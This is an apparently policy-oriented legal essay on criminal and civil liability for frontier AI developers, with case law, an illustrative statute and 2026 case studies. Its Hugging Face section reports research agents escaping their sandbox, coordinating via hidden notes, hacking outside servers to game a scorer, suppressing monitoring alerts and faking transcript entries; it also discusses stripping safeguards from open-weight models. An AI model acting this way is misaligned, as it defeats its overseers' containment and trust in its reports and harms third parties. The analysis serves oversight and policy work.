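A small penalty may not deter a chief executive who could permanently lose customers to a rival by waiting three months for a certificate. But the law would make her American rivals wait too, so she would lose less by obeying it. Suppose that $4 million of the $5 million in the example came from getting ahead of competitors. If they also had to wait, she would gain only $1 million by breaking the law, and a 3% chance of conviction would be enough to deter her. Foreign companies would need certificates to sell in the United States, but it would be hard to punish a developer abroad that published its weights for anyone to download.

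Large spending commitments could weaken the charge's deterrent effect. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had made commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing. A company with large bills may see a delayed product as a threat to its survival. If the chief executive expects to lose her job when the company runs out of money, the threat of losing it after a conviction deters her much less. A penalty can't easily solve this problem, but the regulator could help by making sure that verifiers finish on time, so that companies can plan their spending around the date.

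AI leaders may also be hard to deter because they already accept much greater dangers than jail. In May 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more powerful models. A misdemeanour charge could still deter them from skipping a safety test. Leaders in their position commonly argue that somebody will build the technology anyway and that a careful company should be among the first, but that argument doesn't justify skipping the test. A criminal trial would also affect them personally within a few years, whereas a catastrophe is uncertain and would affect everyone.

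AI executives may be unusually willing to gamble. In Becker's model, people who prefer risk are deterred more by a rise in the chance of conviction than by an equal percentage rise in the punishment. If AI executives are like this, the government would do better to spend money on investigators than to lengthen the maximum sentence.

### Secrecy, relocation and timid releases

The most serious drawback would be less honest safety work. After the Korean law came into force, workers complained that everyone on site was preparing "bulletproof documents" to protect the boss, according to Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss*. An AI company might do the same, or its lawyers might tell researchers to stop putting their worries in writing. Companies can also hide problems by discouraging reports of them. Compensation claims for injuries fell after Australia tightened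 its workplace-safety rules. Most of the fall probably reflected fewer injuries, but some may have come from employers discouraging claims.

The design of the offence can remove much of the incentive to hide test results. If guilt depends only on whether a company had a certificate, a researcher's worried email doesn't help to prove the misdemeanour, so destroying it doesn't help the defence. Some incentive to destroy it would remain, because the email would matter for a felony that required knowledge. Congress could require developers to keep the results of every listed test, and could forbid prosecutors to use a result that the company had promptly reported. Under a similar rule in aviation, American pilots who report an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, unless there was a crime or an accident. The government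 waives the penalty because it would rather learn about the mistake.

Hasnas also worries that strict liability will change who becomes an executive. Drawing on earlier work by the law professors Craig Lerner and Moin Yahya, he distinguishes "ideal entrepreneurs", who take business risks but refuse to break the law, from "swashbucklers", who treat legal penalties as a business expense. If taking care doesn't protect executives from conviction, he argues, the first group will leave and the second will replace them. At AI companies, this would put more reckless executives in charge of the most dangerous models.

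A certificate rule protects careful executives, who need only ask to see the certificate before a release. If anything, it would favour them, because risk-taking competitors would be more likely to break it. Hasnas's objection is stronger if the verifiers are unreliable or the definition of a new model is unclear, since a careful executive might then be convicted and might reasonably prefer another career.

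A developer could also move abroad, but the company would gain little because it would still need a certificate to offer its model to Americans. Its executives might gain more, because the extradition agreement between the United States and the European Union covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of more than one year, which excludes a misdemeanour. A chief executive in Paris could therefore ignore the charge if she never travelled to the United States. Few leaders of large American companies would accept that restriction, and a knowing violation would be a felony in any case.

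The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some idea of how many companies would leave. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan (2008) studied foreign companies that chose between American and British stock exchanges before and after the act. Small companies became less likely to choose the United States, but large companies' preferences did not change. Frontier developers are large, and the American market is probably worth more to them than an American stock listing was to those companies.

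Some executives might become too cautious. Leonce Bargeron, Kenneth Lehn and Chad Zutter found in 2010 that American companies spent less on research and investment, relative to British and Canadian companies, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Some people would welcome slower AI releases, but delay can also leave customers with an older model that has weaker safeguards. An offence based on harm or "unreasonable risk" would encourage excess caution. Under a certificate rule, an executive gains no further protection from the misdemeanour by holding back a model that has passed. Any excess caution would therefore come mainly from the verifiers, because they would share the blame for a bad model but get no credit for a good one that reached customers early.

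## How would criminal charges run alongside civil penalties?

The government could bring both a civil and a criminal case over the same uncertified release, because the constitutional ban on double punishment covers only criminal penalties. An AI statute should allow both, because a civil case can stop a deployment quickly and cost the company a large sum, while a criminal case can send an executive to jail. The main dangers are that officials will use the threat of jail to extract bigger settlements, and that companies will stop reporting accidents that prosecutors could use against them.

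### What each track does better

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who brings it | An agency, the Justice Department or a state attorney general | Prosecutors |
| Who decides | A judge can order a halt; a federal company can usually insist on a jury before it pays a penalty | A jury decides guilt and a judge sets the sentence |
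| Speed | A halt can take days, a penalty much longer | Often a year or more |
| Maximum payment for one 30-day release | $30 million, at $1 million a day | $200,000, unless prosecutors prove a larger gain or loss |
| Effect on an executive | A fine or an industry ban | Up to a year in jail and a criminal record |

The civil maximum in the table uses the FRONTIER Act's top daily rate for reporting violations and is 150 times the ordinary criminal maximum. Congress would therefore need the misdemeanour for executives rather than for fining companies, because a company can protect its executives from almost any fine but not from jail.

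The difference between the civil and criminal burdens of proof matters less when guilt depends on a missing certificate, because that can be proved from the agency's register under either standard. But suppose the parties dispute whether the law covers a fine-tuned model. If jurors think there is a 70% chance that it counts as a new model, the company should lose a civil case but win a criminal one. Officials could sensibly use civil cases to settle unclear questions about what the statute covers, and prosecute only clear violations.

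### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The knowledge requirement in federal hacking law would have made a criminal charge difficult. Johnson reports that some experts want the Federal Trade Commission to treat such hacks as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and Bonta sued under a state law against such practices. He filed the suit less than seven weeks after serving a subpoena on 30 September.

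According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of its Unfair Competition Law, the return of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits from the violations. It also wants a judge to declare OpenAI's practices a public nuisance, an interference with rights the whole community shares, and order the company to end it.

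The total penalty depends on what counts as one violation. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each were one violation by both defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total only $400,000. If the court counted misleading statements to customers instead, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, mostly by counting individual communications. California's law lets the judge decide what counts as one violation, which is workable for a civil penalty but would be a poor basis for a crime.

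Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under a strict-liability statute, neither point would be a defence, though both could affect the size of a penalty.

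Florida was already conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI when it filed a civil suit against the company and Sam Altman in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Altman may have to decide whether to answer questions in the civil case while prosecutors are still investigating.

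### When is a civil penalty a second punishment?

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody shall be "twice put in jeopardy" for the same offence. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a civil penalty can bar a later prosecution. A federal regulator had concluded that John Hudson, who controlled two small banks in Oklahoma, and two colleagues had arranged loans in other people's names for Hudson's benefit. In 1989 the three men settled, agreeing to pay a total of $44,000 and stay out of banking. In 1992 federal prosecutors charged them over the same loans.

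The Court allowed the prosecution. A judge first asks whether Congress meant the penalty to be civil. If so, the judge treats it as criminal only on "the clearest proof" that it is punitive in purpose or effect. Seven factors guide that decision:

- whether the penalty restrains the person
- whether people have historically regarded it as punishment
- whether it requires a guilty mind
- whether it serves retribution and deterrence
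- whether the conduct is already a crime
- whether the penalty has some other purpose
- whether it is excessive for that purpose.

The banking penalties easily qualified as civil because the statute called them civil, Congress had given an agency the power to impose them, and officials could do so without proving bad faith.

*Hudson* also abandoned a test that had protected some defendants. Irwin Halper had defrauded Medicare of $585 by overcharging it $9 on each of 65 claims, and had already been sentenced to prison when the government sought $130,000 in civil penalties. In 1989 the Court held that a civil penalty so far out of proportion to the government's loss could be a second punishment. Eight years later it found that test unworkable, because every civil penalty deters to some extent.

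An AI statute should therefore call its daily penalties civil, let the agency impose them, and require no proof of a guilty mind. A company could still challenge a civil penalty as excessive under the Eighth Amendment, but it would have little chance of using that penalty to block a prosecution.

The ban on double punishment matters more when both cases are criminal. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Hudson*, would have decided it on an older rule that two offences are different if each contains an element the other lacks. The misdemeanour has no element the knowing felony lacks, so the two would count as the same offence under that rule. In *Brown v. Ohio* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a man who had pleaded guilty to joyriding could not later be charged with stealing the same car. An executive who quickly pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour could therefore block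 a felony charge over the same release. The Court has left room for an exception if prosecutors could not have found the extra facts earlier, but they should still review the company's emails before accepting a plea.

### Evidence from the civil case

The leading case on sharing evidence between civil and criminal cases is *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a food and drug case in which the Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of Kordel and Feldten, the president and vice-president of Detroit Vital Foods. In June 1960, three months after the FDA ordered an investigation, the government asked a court to seize two of the company's products. The FDA then sent the company written questions in the civil case and, within two weeks, gave notice that it was considering prosecution. The company asked the judge to postpone its answers until any criminal case was over. The judge refused, and Feldten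 answered. The government indicted the company and both men in 1963.

An appeals court threw out the officers' convictions because it thought they had been forced to choose between losing the products, lying and incriminating themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Feldten could have invoked the Fifth Amendment and never did. The company had no such right, so it had to appoint someone who could answer for it without fear of self-incrimination, and it could not avoid answering by choosing a spokesman who planned to stay silent. The Court wrote that requiring the FDA to choose between a civil and a criminal case would "stultify enforcement of federal law", because officials must act quickly against a dangerous product and may not yet know enough to decide on charges.

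The Court suggested that it might have ruled differently if the government had brought the civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or had hidden the fact that it was considering one. It might also have done so if the defendants had lacked a lawyer or had reason to fear prejudicial publicity. The Court assumed that a judge should postpone the questions if nobody at a company could answer them without a real risk of self-incrimination.

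An AI company's test logs, release approvals and messages would be available to the lawyers in both cases. Its chief executive could stay silent, but since 1976 the Supreme Court has allowed decision-makers in civil cases to hold a person's silence against them. An executive who is a defendant in both cases must therefore choose between staying silent, which could hurt them in the civil case, and testifying, which could hurt them in the criminal one.

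Evidence moves less freely from prosecutors to civil lawyers than the other way, because grand jury secrecy generally keeps prosecutors from sharing testimony without a court order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*, part of its manual for federal lawyers, therefore tells them to consider other ways of getting documents that both teams can use. It also tells prosecutors who drop a case against an individual for lack of proof to consult their civil colleagues, who may still be able to win a civil case.

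Federal judges have often paused a civil case until the criminal one ends, sometimes at the request of prosecutors. Prosecutors have reason to ask, since civil procedure lets a defendant question government witnesses under oath long before trial. But a two-year pause would be dangerous if it left an untested model on sale. The AI statute should let a judge postpone questioning and civil penalties, but not an order to withdraw the model.

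Congress could also copy the notice that Kordel's company received. Food and drug law calls for the agency to give people a chance to present their views before referring them for prosecution. Testimony in the case suggested that fewer than 10% of such notices led to charges. For an AI developer, the hearing would be an inexpensive way to expose an error in the register.

### What a conviction settles

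A conviction can decide much of a later civil suit, because a court will usually stop the defendant from disputing facts that prosecutors have already proved beyond a reasonable doubt. An acquittal does not help the defendant in the same way, since jurors may doubt guilt and still think it likely, and the civil standard of proof is lower. In 1938 the Supreme Court let the government collect a 50% civil tax penalty from a banker whom a jury had acquitted of tax evasion.

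A conviction for the AI misdemeanour would establish only that the company released a covered model without a certificate. A hospital suing the company after losing its records in a cyberattack would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack and that the missing tests mattered. A felony conviction would help the hospital more, because it would also establish what the company knew. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If such a bill passed, companies would have more reason to fight even a minor charge.

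Two features of existing law reduce that pressure. Judges may decline to treat an issue as settled by the criminal case if the defendant had little reason to fight that case hard, which could be true when the penalty is a small fine. With the court's permission, a defendant can also plead no contest, accepting punishment without admitting guilt, and the plea generally cannot be used as evidence in a civil suit. An AI company that expected lawsuits would try to plead no contest. Judges should be slow to allow this when the release injured people, because the victims would have to prove everything from the beginning.

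### Fines without a jury

Agencies used to have a much faster way to collect civil penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission could accuse someone of fraud, try the case before its own judge and impose a fine, with limited review afterwards. It fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, $300,000 this way, but in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "Suits at common law", and the Court reasoned that this included a case seeking a punitive penalty for conduct close to common-law fraud.

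The Court left an exception for "public rights", which covers subjects such as immigration, taxes and public benefits. In 1977 it applied the exception to workplace-safety fines, partly because those rules had no common-law equivalent. A fine for a missing AI certificate looks more like a safety fine than a fraud case, so an agency might be able to impose it alone. But the Court read the exception narrowly in *Jarkesy*, and a fine for misleading a verifier would look a lot like fraud, so a drafter should not rely on the exception.

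The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) offers a safer model. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both paid, then argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury. On 4 June 2026 the Court ruled against them eight to one, because the orders had never obliged them to pay. If a company ignores an FCC order, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, which considers it afresh. Until then the FCC can't seize assets, charge interest or hold the unpaid order against the company. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment, but he would have returned the companies' money because they had paid believing they had to.

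In practice, an agency's fine becomes a starting point for negotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says more companies may refuse to pay and wait for a suit, which the Justice Department might never bring. The paper suggests that Congress could give an agency its own power to sue, or let companies choose between the agency's judge and a federal court.

An AI agency should have the power to sue, because the Justice Department already decides whether to prosecute and might lack the time or will to bring either a criminal or a civil case. Congress should also be careful about letting the agency refuse a new certificate because of an unpaid fine. A company would then have to pay to stay in business, and payment would no longer be optional in the way the Court required. The agency could still consider the underlying violation if the company had a fresh chance to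 dispute it.

*Jarkesy* and the AT&T case narrow the gap in speed between civil penalties and criminal charges, because a company can now force a jury trial over a federal penalty as well as over a criminal charge. Orders to stop are different, since judges have traditionally issued them without juries. The Seventh Amendment also doesn't bind state courts. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges decide civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI probably won't get a jury on that part of Bonta's case.

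### Several governments at once

A federal conviction would not protect a company from a state one. In *Gamble v. United States* (2019), Alabama had convicted Terance Gamble of possessing a gun despite an earlier felony, and federal prosecutors then charged him over the same gun, which added nearly three years to his time in prison. The Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, the old rule that a crime against a state and a crime against the United States are separate offences, even if their elements are identical. Since a frontier model is usually available in every state, all fifty could in theory bring charges over the same release. Justice Department policy discourages a federal prosecution after a state one unless an important federal interest remains, but it doesn't bind the states.

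Congress can prevent duplication by pre-empting (overriding) state law. It should do so expressly, because it is hard to predict how courts will treat a statute that doesn't mention pre-emption. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that largely copied a federal crime concerning immigrants' registration papers, because it thought Congress had left no room for states in that field. In 2020 it let Kansas prosecute people who used stolen identities to get jobs, saying that overlap with federal law was not enough to defeat a state charge.

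A sensible clause would bar states from requiring their own certificates while leaving general laws on fraud, nuisance and homicide in place. Without that bar, a developer might need fifty approvals for a weekly update. Bonta's suit rests on general laws, so it would survive such a clause, but a clause that barred any state action "relating to" AI models might end it. There is some precedent for reading such clauses narrowly. Federal law barred state rules on cigarette advertising based on smoking and health, but in 2008 the Supreme Court let smokers sue over allegedly deceptive claims about "light" cigarettes because the duty not to deceive applies to every business.

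Under the Justice Department's policy against "piling on", its manual instructs lawyers to avoid duplicate fines by considering what a company has paid to other federal, state, local or foreign authorities for the same misconduct. The manual also restates prosecutors' ethical duty not to use the threat of criminal charges unfairly to extract civil payments. Neither instruction stops the department's lawyers from seeking money for victims.

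*Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how the department's Criminal Division applies the policy. A company must disclose the other investigations early and ask for a coordinated settlement. Prosecutors should put victims first, and federal fines go into a fund for crime victims, so prosecutors generally should not reduce a fine to reflect a penalty paid into a state's general treasury. Penalties in a California unfair-competition case go to government rather than to victims, so OpenAI might get little federal credit for paying them. The memo creates no rights that a company can enforce, and a future administration could withdraw it, so a permanent rule would have to be in the statute.

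### Three ways to combine them

Congress could require a civil penalty first and reserve criminal charges for repeated or serious violations. Companies would find the system predictable, and no one would go to jail for a clerical lapse. But an executive could plan on one violation without criminal charges, and publishing a dangerous model's weights even once could do serious harm.

The statute could let enforcers choose between criminal charges and civil penalties. That would make a conviction possible from the first release, and deterrence depends mostly on the chance of conviction. But officials could also drop the criminal charge in exchange for a larger civil settlement. Suppose a company faces a civil penalty of up to $30 million and its lawyers expect it to lose $15 million. If officials offer to drop a misdemeanour charge against the chief executive, the board might agree to settle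 for $25 million. Shareholders would then pay an extra $10 million to keep her out of court, and the government would collect more money but deter executives less.

Crediting one payment against the other makes the total predictable. If a jury-backed criminal fine came to $80 million and the company had already paid a $30 million civil penalty for the same release, it would owe another $50 million. Companies would not have to fear paying twice, and regulators could settle early without undermining a prosecution. The weakness is that a large civil payment would cancel out a $200,000 misdemeanour fine, so the company would pay nothing more if convicted.

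| Design | Settlement bargaining | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Civil first | Stakes are low for a first violation; little pressure on executives | Fairly safe for a first incident, riskier after that |
| Either track | Executives may use company money to avoid charges | Most frightening, unless the law protects reports |
| Credit between payments | Companies can settle early with one authority | Reduces the financial cost of reporting, but not the risk of jail |

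The best choice is to let enforcers use either track and credit money paid on one against the other, with two restrictions. Officials should resolve any charge against an individual separately from the company's payment and, if they drop the charge, explain why to the judge. Prosecutors should also remain free not to charge trivial lapses. Under food and drug law, officials already need not report minor violations for prosecution if a written warning would serve the public interest. The AI agency could refer every uncertified release to prosecutors, recommending a warning where that would serve the public interest. A company that ignored the warning would then commit the knowing felony.

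### Should prosecutors be able to use incident reports?

OpenAI has published only 27 of the more than 80 loss-of-control incidents it disclosed to investigators, according to Xinhua. The complaint uses the gap as evidence that the company misled the public, but it also relies on what OpenAI did publish. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival lab could reasonably conclude that the lab should publish less.

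Water pollution law deals with this problem by treating individuals and companies differently. Anyone in charge of a ship or plant that spills oil must notify the government immediately, and failing to do so is a felony. In return, prosecutors can't use the notification against an individual in a criminal case, except to prosecute them for lying, but they can use it against the company. The distinction follows *Kordel*, since a company has no right to silence.

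An AI statute could start with the same rule for individuals. For the company, it should go further and bar prosecutors from using a prompt, truthful report in a prosecution for the strict-liability misdemeanour. They would lose very little, because the register would still show that the company had no certificate. This protection should not extend to the knowing felony. Otherwise a developer could release a model it knew had failed a test, report the fact the next morning and make its own admission unusable.

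The protection should cover the report but not the events it describes. Otherwise, a company would have a reason to put every embarrassing document into a report. Federal highway law provides a precedent. To encourage local governments to identify dangerous roads, Congress barred federal and state courts from admitting safety data that those governments collect for a federal programme. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2003 but held that it didn't protect accident records that the police had compiled for their own purposes. Similarly, an AI developer's test logs and emails should stay available to investigators who obtain them in the ordinary way.

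Because the highway rule binds state courts, it also addresses the problem that more than one government can bring a case. A federal promise would be worth much less to a developer if a state attorney general could put the confidential report in a complaint. But Congress should not extend the promise to public statements. Bonta's case is partly about whether OpenAI deceived the public, and a court could not decide that without reading the company's public statements.

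## How would a draft statute decide real cases?

A statute that depends on certificates and sealed test environments would give clear but not always fair verdicts in three cases from 2026. OpenAI would be guilty because of how it set up its tests before the July break-in at Hugging Face, not because it deployed a model. It would not be guilty of releasing a coding model that critics say lacked promised safeguards, provided a verifier had certified the model. In the case of a Chinese model whose safeguards somebody removed, the people a US court could most easily reach would include some who did little wrong.

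### An illustrative statute

The statute below is the author's illustration, and no legislature is considering it. A "covered model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and the training of any model it builds on. The "Schedule" is a list of dated tests that the Secretary of Commerce can change only by rule.

| Clause | Text | Choice made | Strongest alternative |
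|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | No person shall deploy a covered model, or cause its deployment, without a current certificate. A person deploys a model by making it available to anyone else, or by using it in their own business except to test it. Releasing a substantially modified model is a new deployment. | Covers internal use but not testing | Public release only, which is easier to detect |
| 2. Tests | No person shall test a covered model's ability to attack computers if the model can send data to any machine that has internet access. | A rule about network layout | A duty of reasonable containment, which would cover more accidents |
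| 3. Condition | A certificate is a verifier's signed statement that the model, in the form described, scored below the limit on every test in the Schedule. The Commerce Department licenses verifiers and assigns them to developers. If the public can download the model, the verifier shall test it with its safeguards removed. | Private verifiers that developers can't choose | Government approval of each release |
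| 4. Mental state | Prosecutors must prove that someone chose to deploy or test the model. They need not prove that the accused knew, or should have known, about the missing certificate or the internet access. | No fault needed for the breach | Negligence |
| 5. Defences | Good-faith reliance on a mistaken certificate, or on the Secretary's written answer, is a defence. If an officer produces evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation, prosecutors must disprove it. | Narrow defences | A general due-diligence defence |
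| 6. Penalties | An individual faces up to one year in jail and a $100,000 fine for each release or series of tests. A company faces a fine for each day, up to $1 million or 4% of its average daily revenue, whichever is greater. For published weights, the daily fine ends when the publisher removes the files it controls. | Fines by the day, jail by the release | Fines of twice the gain or loss |
| 7. Felony | Anyone who breaks clause 1 or 2 knowing the facts that make it a violation, or who knowingly gives a verifier false information, faces up to three years in prison. | Depends on knowledge | A second conviction, without proof of knowledge |
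| 8. Civil cases | The Department may seek an order to stop and a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. Courts credit money paid in one case against the other. Prosecutors may not use a prompt, truthful report to prove the misdemeanour. States may enforce general laws but may not require their own certificates. | Either track from the first violation | Civil penalties first, with prosecution for repeat or serious violations |

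The due-diligence version, also considered in each case, has the same clauses, except that clause 5 acquits anyone who proves they took all reasonable care.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It meant to keep many of the training and test environments off the internet, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted and that had internet access to download packages. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

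| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory during training, then used it to reach the internet | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping was not required |
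| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws they knew of and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Found new flaws, got back online and collected exposed Hugging Face credentials | No response until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | No response until 19 July |
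| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert led staff to start stopping the tests, link the activity to Hugging Face and disclose it |

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents already had a way to work out the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each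 answer.

Under the draft, OpenAI did not break clause 1, because it was testing the models and the definition of deployment excludes tests. The certificate in clause 3 is therefore irrelevant. But OpenAI did break clause 2, because the models could send data to Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet. The company did not know about the flaws that the agents exploited, but it had set up the connection itself. It could have complied by keeping the packages on an offline server, though this would have been less convenient.

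Clause 4 makes the company's ignorance of the flaws irrelevant, and neither defence in clause 5 applies. The maximum fine would be at least $13 million for the 13 days from the restart on 7 July to 19 July, when staff began stopping the tests. An executive with authority over the research systems could face up to a year in jail. Clause 8's power to stop the tests would have achieved nothing, because the public learned of OpenAI's involvement only after the company had acted.

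Clause 7 would be unfair. The engineers who ran Artifactory knew it was online, and the testers knew they were running a hacking test. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court accepted that jurors could add together what a company's different employees knew. OpenAI could therefore be guilty of a felony even if no single employee knew both facts. Anthropic could be in the same position over the three intrusions it found in its own tests. The felony should require that at least one person knew all the facts.

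Clause 2 is also too narrow, because the message board first appeared in ordinary training, not in hacking tests. On 8 May an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through Artifactory because it could not open some linked files. Extending the ban on internet access to all training would stop companies from teaching models to browse the web. A drafter would therefore need a separate rule for training, perhaps one requiring live monitoring of agents that can run code.

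In the due-diligence version, the trial would be about whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The company could point out that it had isolated each agent's environment, and that it took the compromised service offline and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker within about a day of finding it. Prosecutors could point to the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained, in a letter on behalf of several states, that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its environment was isolated. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. This admission is probably enough to convict, since OpenAI had a suitable safeguard and did not use it.

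Such a trial would be much harder to run. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. To get through them, they relied on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had faked some entries. Under clause 2, prosecutors would need only a diagram of the network. The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and a trial about care would increase that risk.

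Slabe's due-diligence offence might not apply, because it requires harm above a threshold. Xinhua, citing Hugging Face, reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets. If Congress set the threshold at the level in California's SB 53, the incident would be far below it.

Existing criminal law probably doesn't cover the break-in either. Federal hacking law requires knowledge of the facts that made the access unauthorised, and OpenAI's account suggests that nobody there knew of the attack until it was over. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, but an AI system can't be a defendant, and no court has treated an AI system's reasoning as its developer's knowledge. Prosecutors' best evidence is that staff had seen agents get online in May, but that doesn't show staff knew the agents would enter another company's computers. Bailey, the former Justice Department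 official who would not bring such a charge, also told Johnson that changing the law might not help, because statutes like this are supposed to be technology-neutral.

California's AI law did not apply to the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That leaves civil claims such as California's suit. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, although one expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect the company's lead over competitors.

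### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 made large developers' published safety frameworks binding. OpenAI's framework grades models by how dangerous their abilities are, and this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level and chose the grade as a precaution.

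The framework calls for extra safeguards at this grade to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by launching without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that the model could not.

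OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the launch, and noted that an earlier, weaker model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

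Under the draft, the launch was a deployment because customers got access to the model. OpenAI would be guilty if it launched before a verifier had certified the model, however thorough its internal review had been. With a certificate, it would be innocent even if the Midas Project was right about the framework. Jurors would not have to interpret the framework in either case.

The draft would also treat cautious developers better than the present law does. OpenAI's alleged duty arose because it chose the higher grade when it was unsure, and a company that rated a similar model lower would have avoided the dispute. Under the draft, a developer's own grade would not affect its guilt, so developers would have less reason to choose a low one.

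A public launch without a certificate would nearly always be a felony under clause 7, because a company knows whether it has one. That is reasonable for a company that ignores the rule. It is harsher on a company that honestly thinks its new model is only a minor update to a certified one, because the clause requires only that the company knew the facts, not the law. That company would have to ask the Secretary for a written answer before the launch, and clause 5 would protect it if the answer was wrong.

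Under the draft, a company could break a safety promise without committing a crime, which may seem wrong. This is because clause 3 has the verifier check only the tests in the Schedule, which concern weapons and hacking. The verifier could instead list the promised safeguards in the certificate, so that a model released without them would be uncertified. But the list would have to be specific, such as a named monitoring program that runs on every session. If it repeated wording like OpenAI's, the same argument would continue in a criminal court. Promises too general for such a list should remain a matter for civil law.

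Under the due-diligence version, OpenAI could seek an acquittal even if it had launched without a certificate. It would present its tests and its advisory group's opinion. Prosecutors would reply that the tests measured long-range independence only indirectly. The outcome would be hard to predict, and the case would be about the quality of the company's research instead of the missing certificate.

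Under existing law, OpenAI faces no criminal charge over the release. California could seek up to $1 million per violation, but it would have to persuade a court that its reading of the framework is right.

### Kimi K3 without its safeguards

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A Hugging Face user called 0xpwdz has posted an altered copy and claims in its description that more than 98% of the safeguards are gone. That figure does not come from an independent test.

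K3's original safeguards were already weak. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that the safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting to write attack code (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard also got K3 to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

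Under clause 3, the verifier would have tested K3 with its safeguards removed. The rule exists because, as UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, people can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and run copies that no one can monitor. Whether K3 would have passed depends on the limit. The institutes tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

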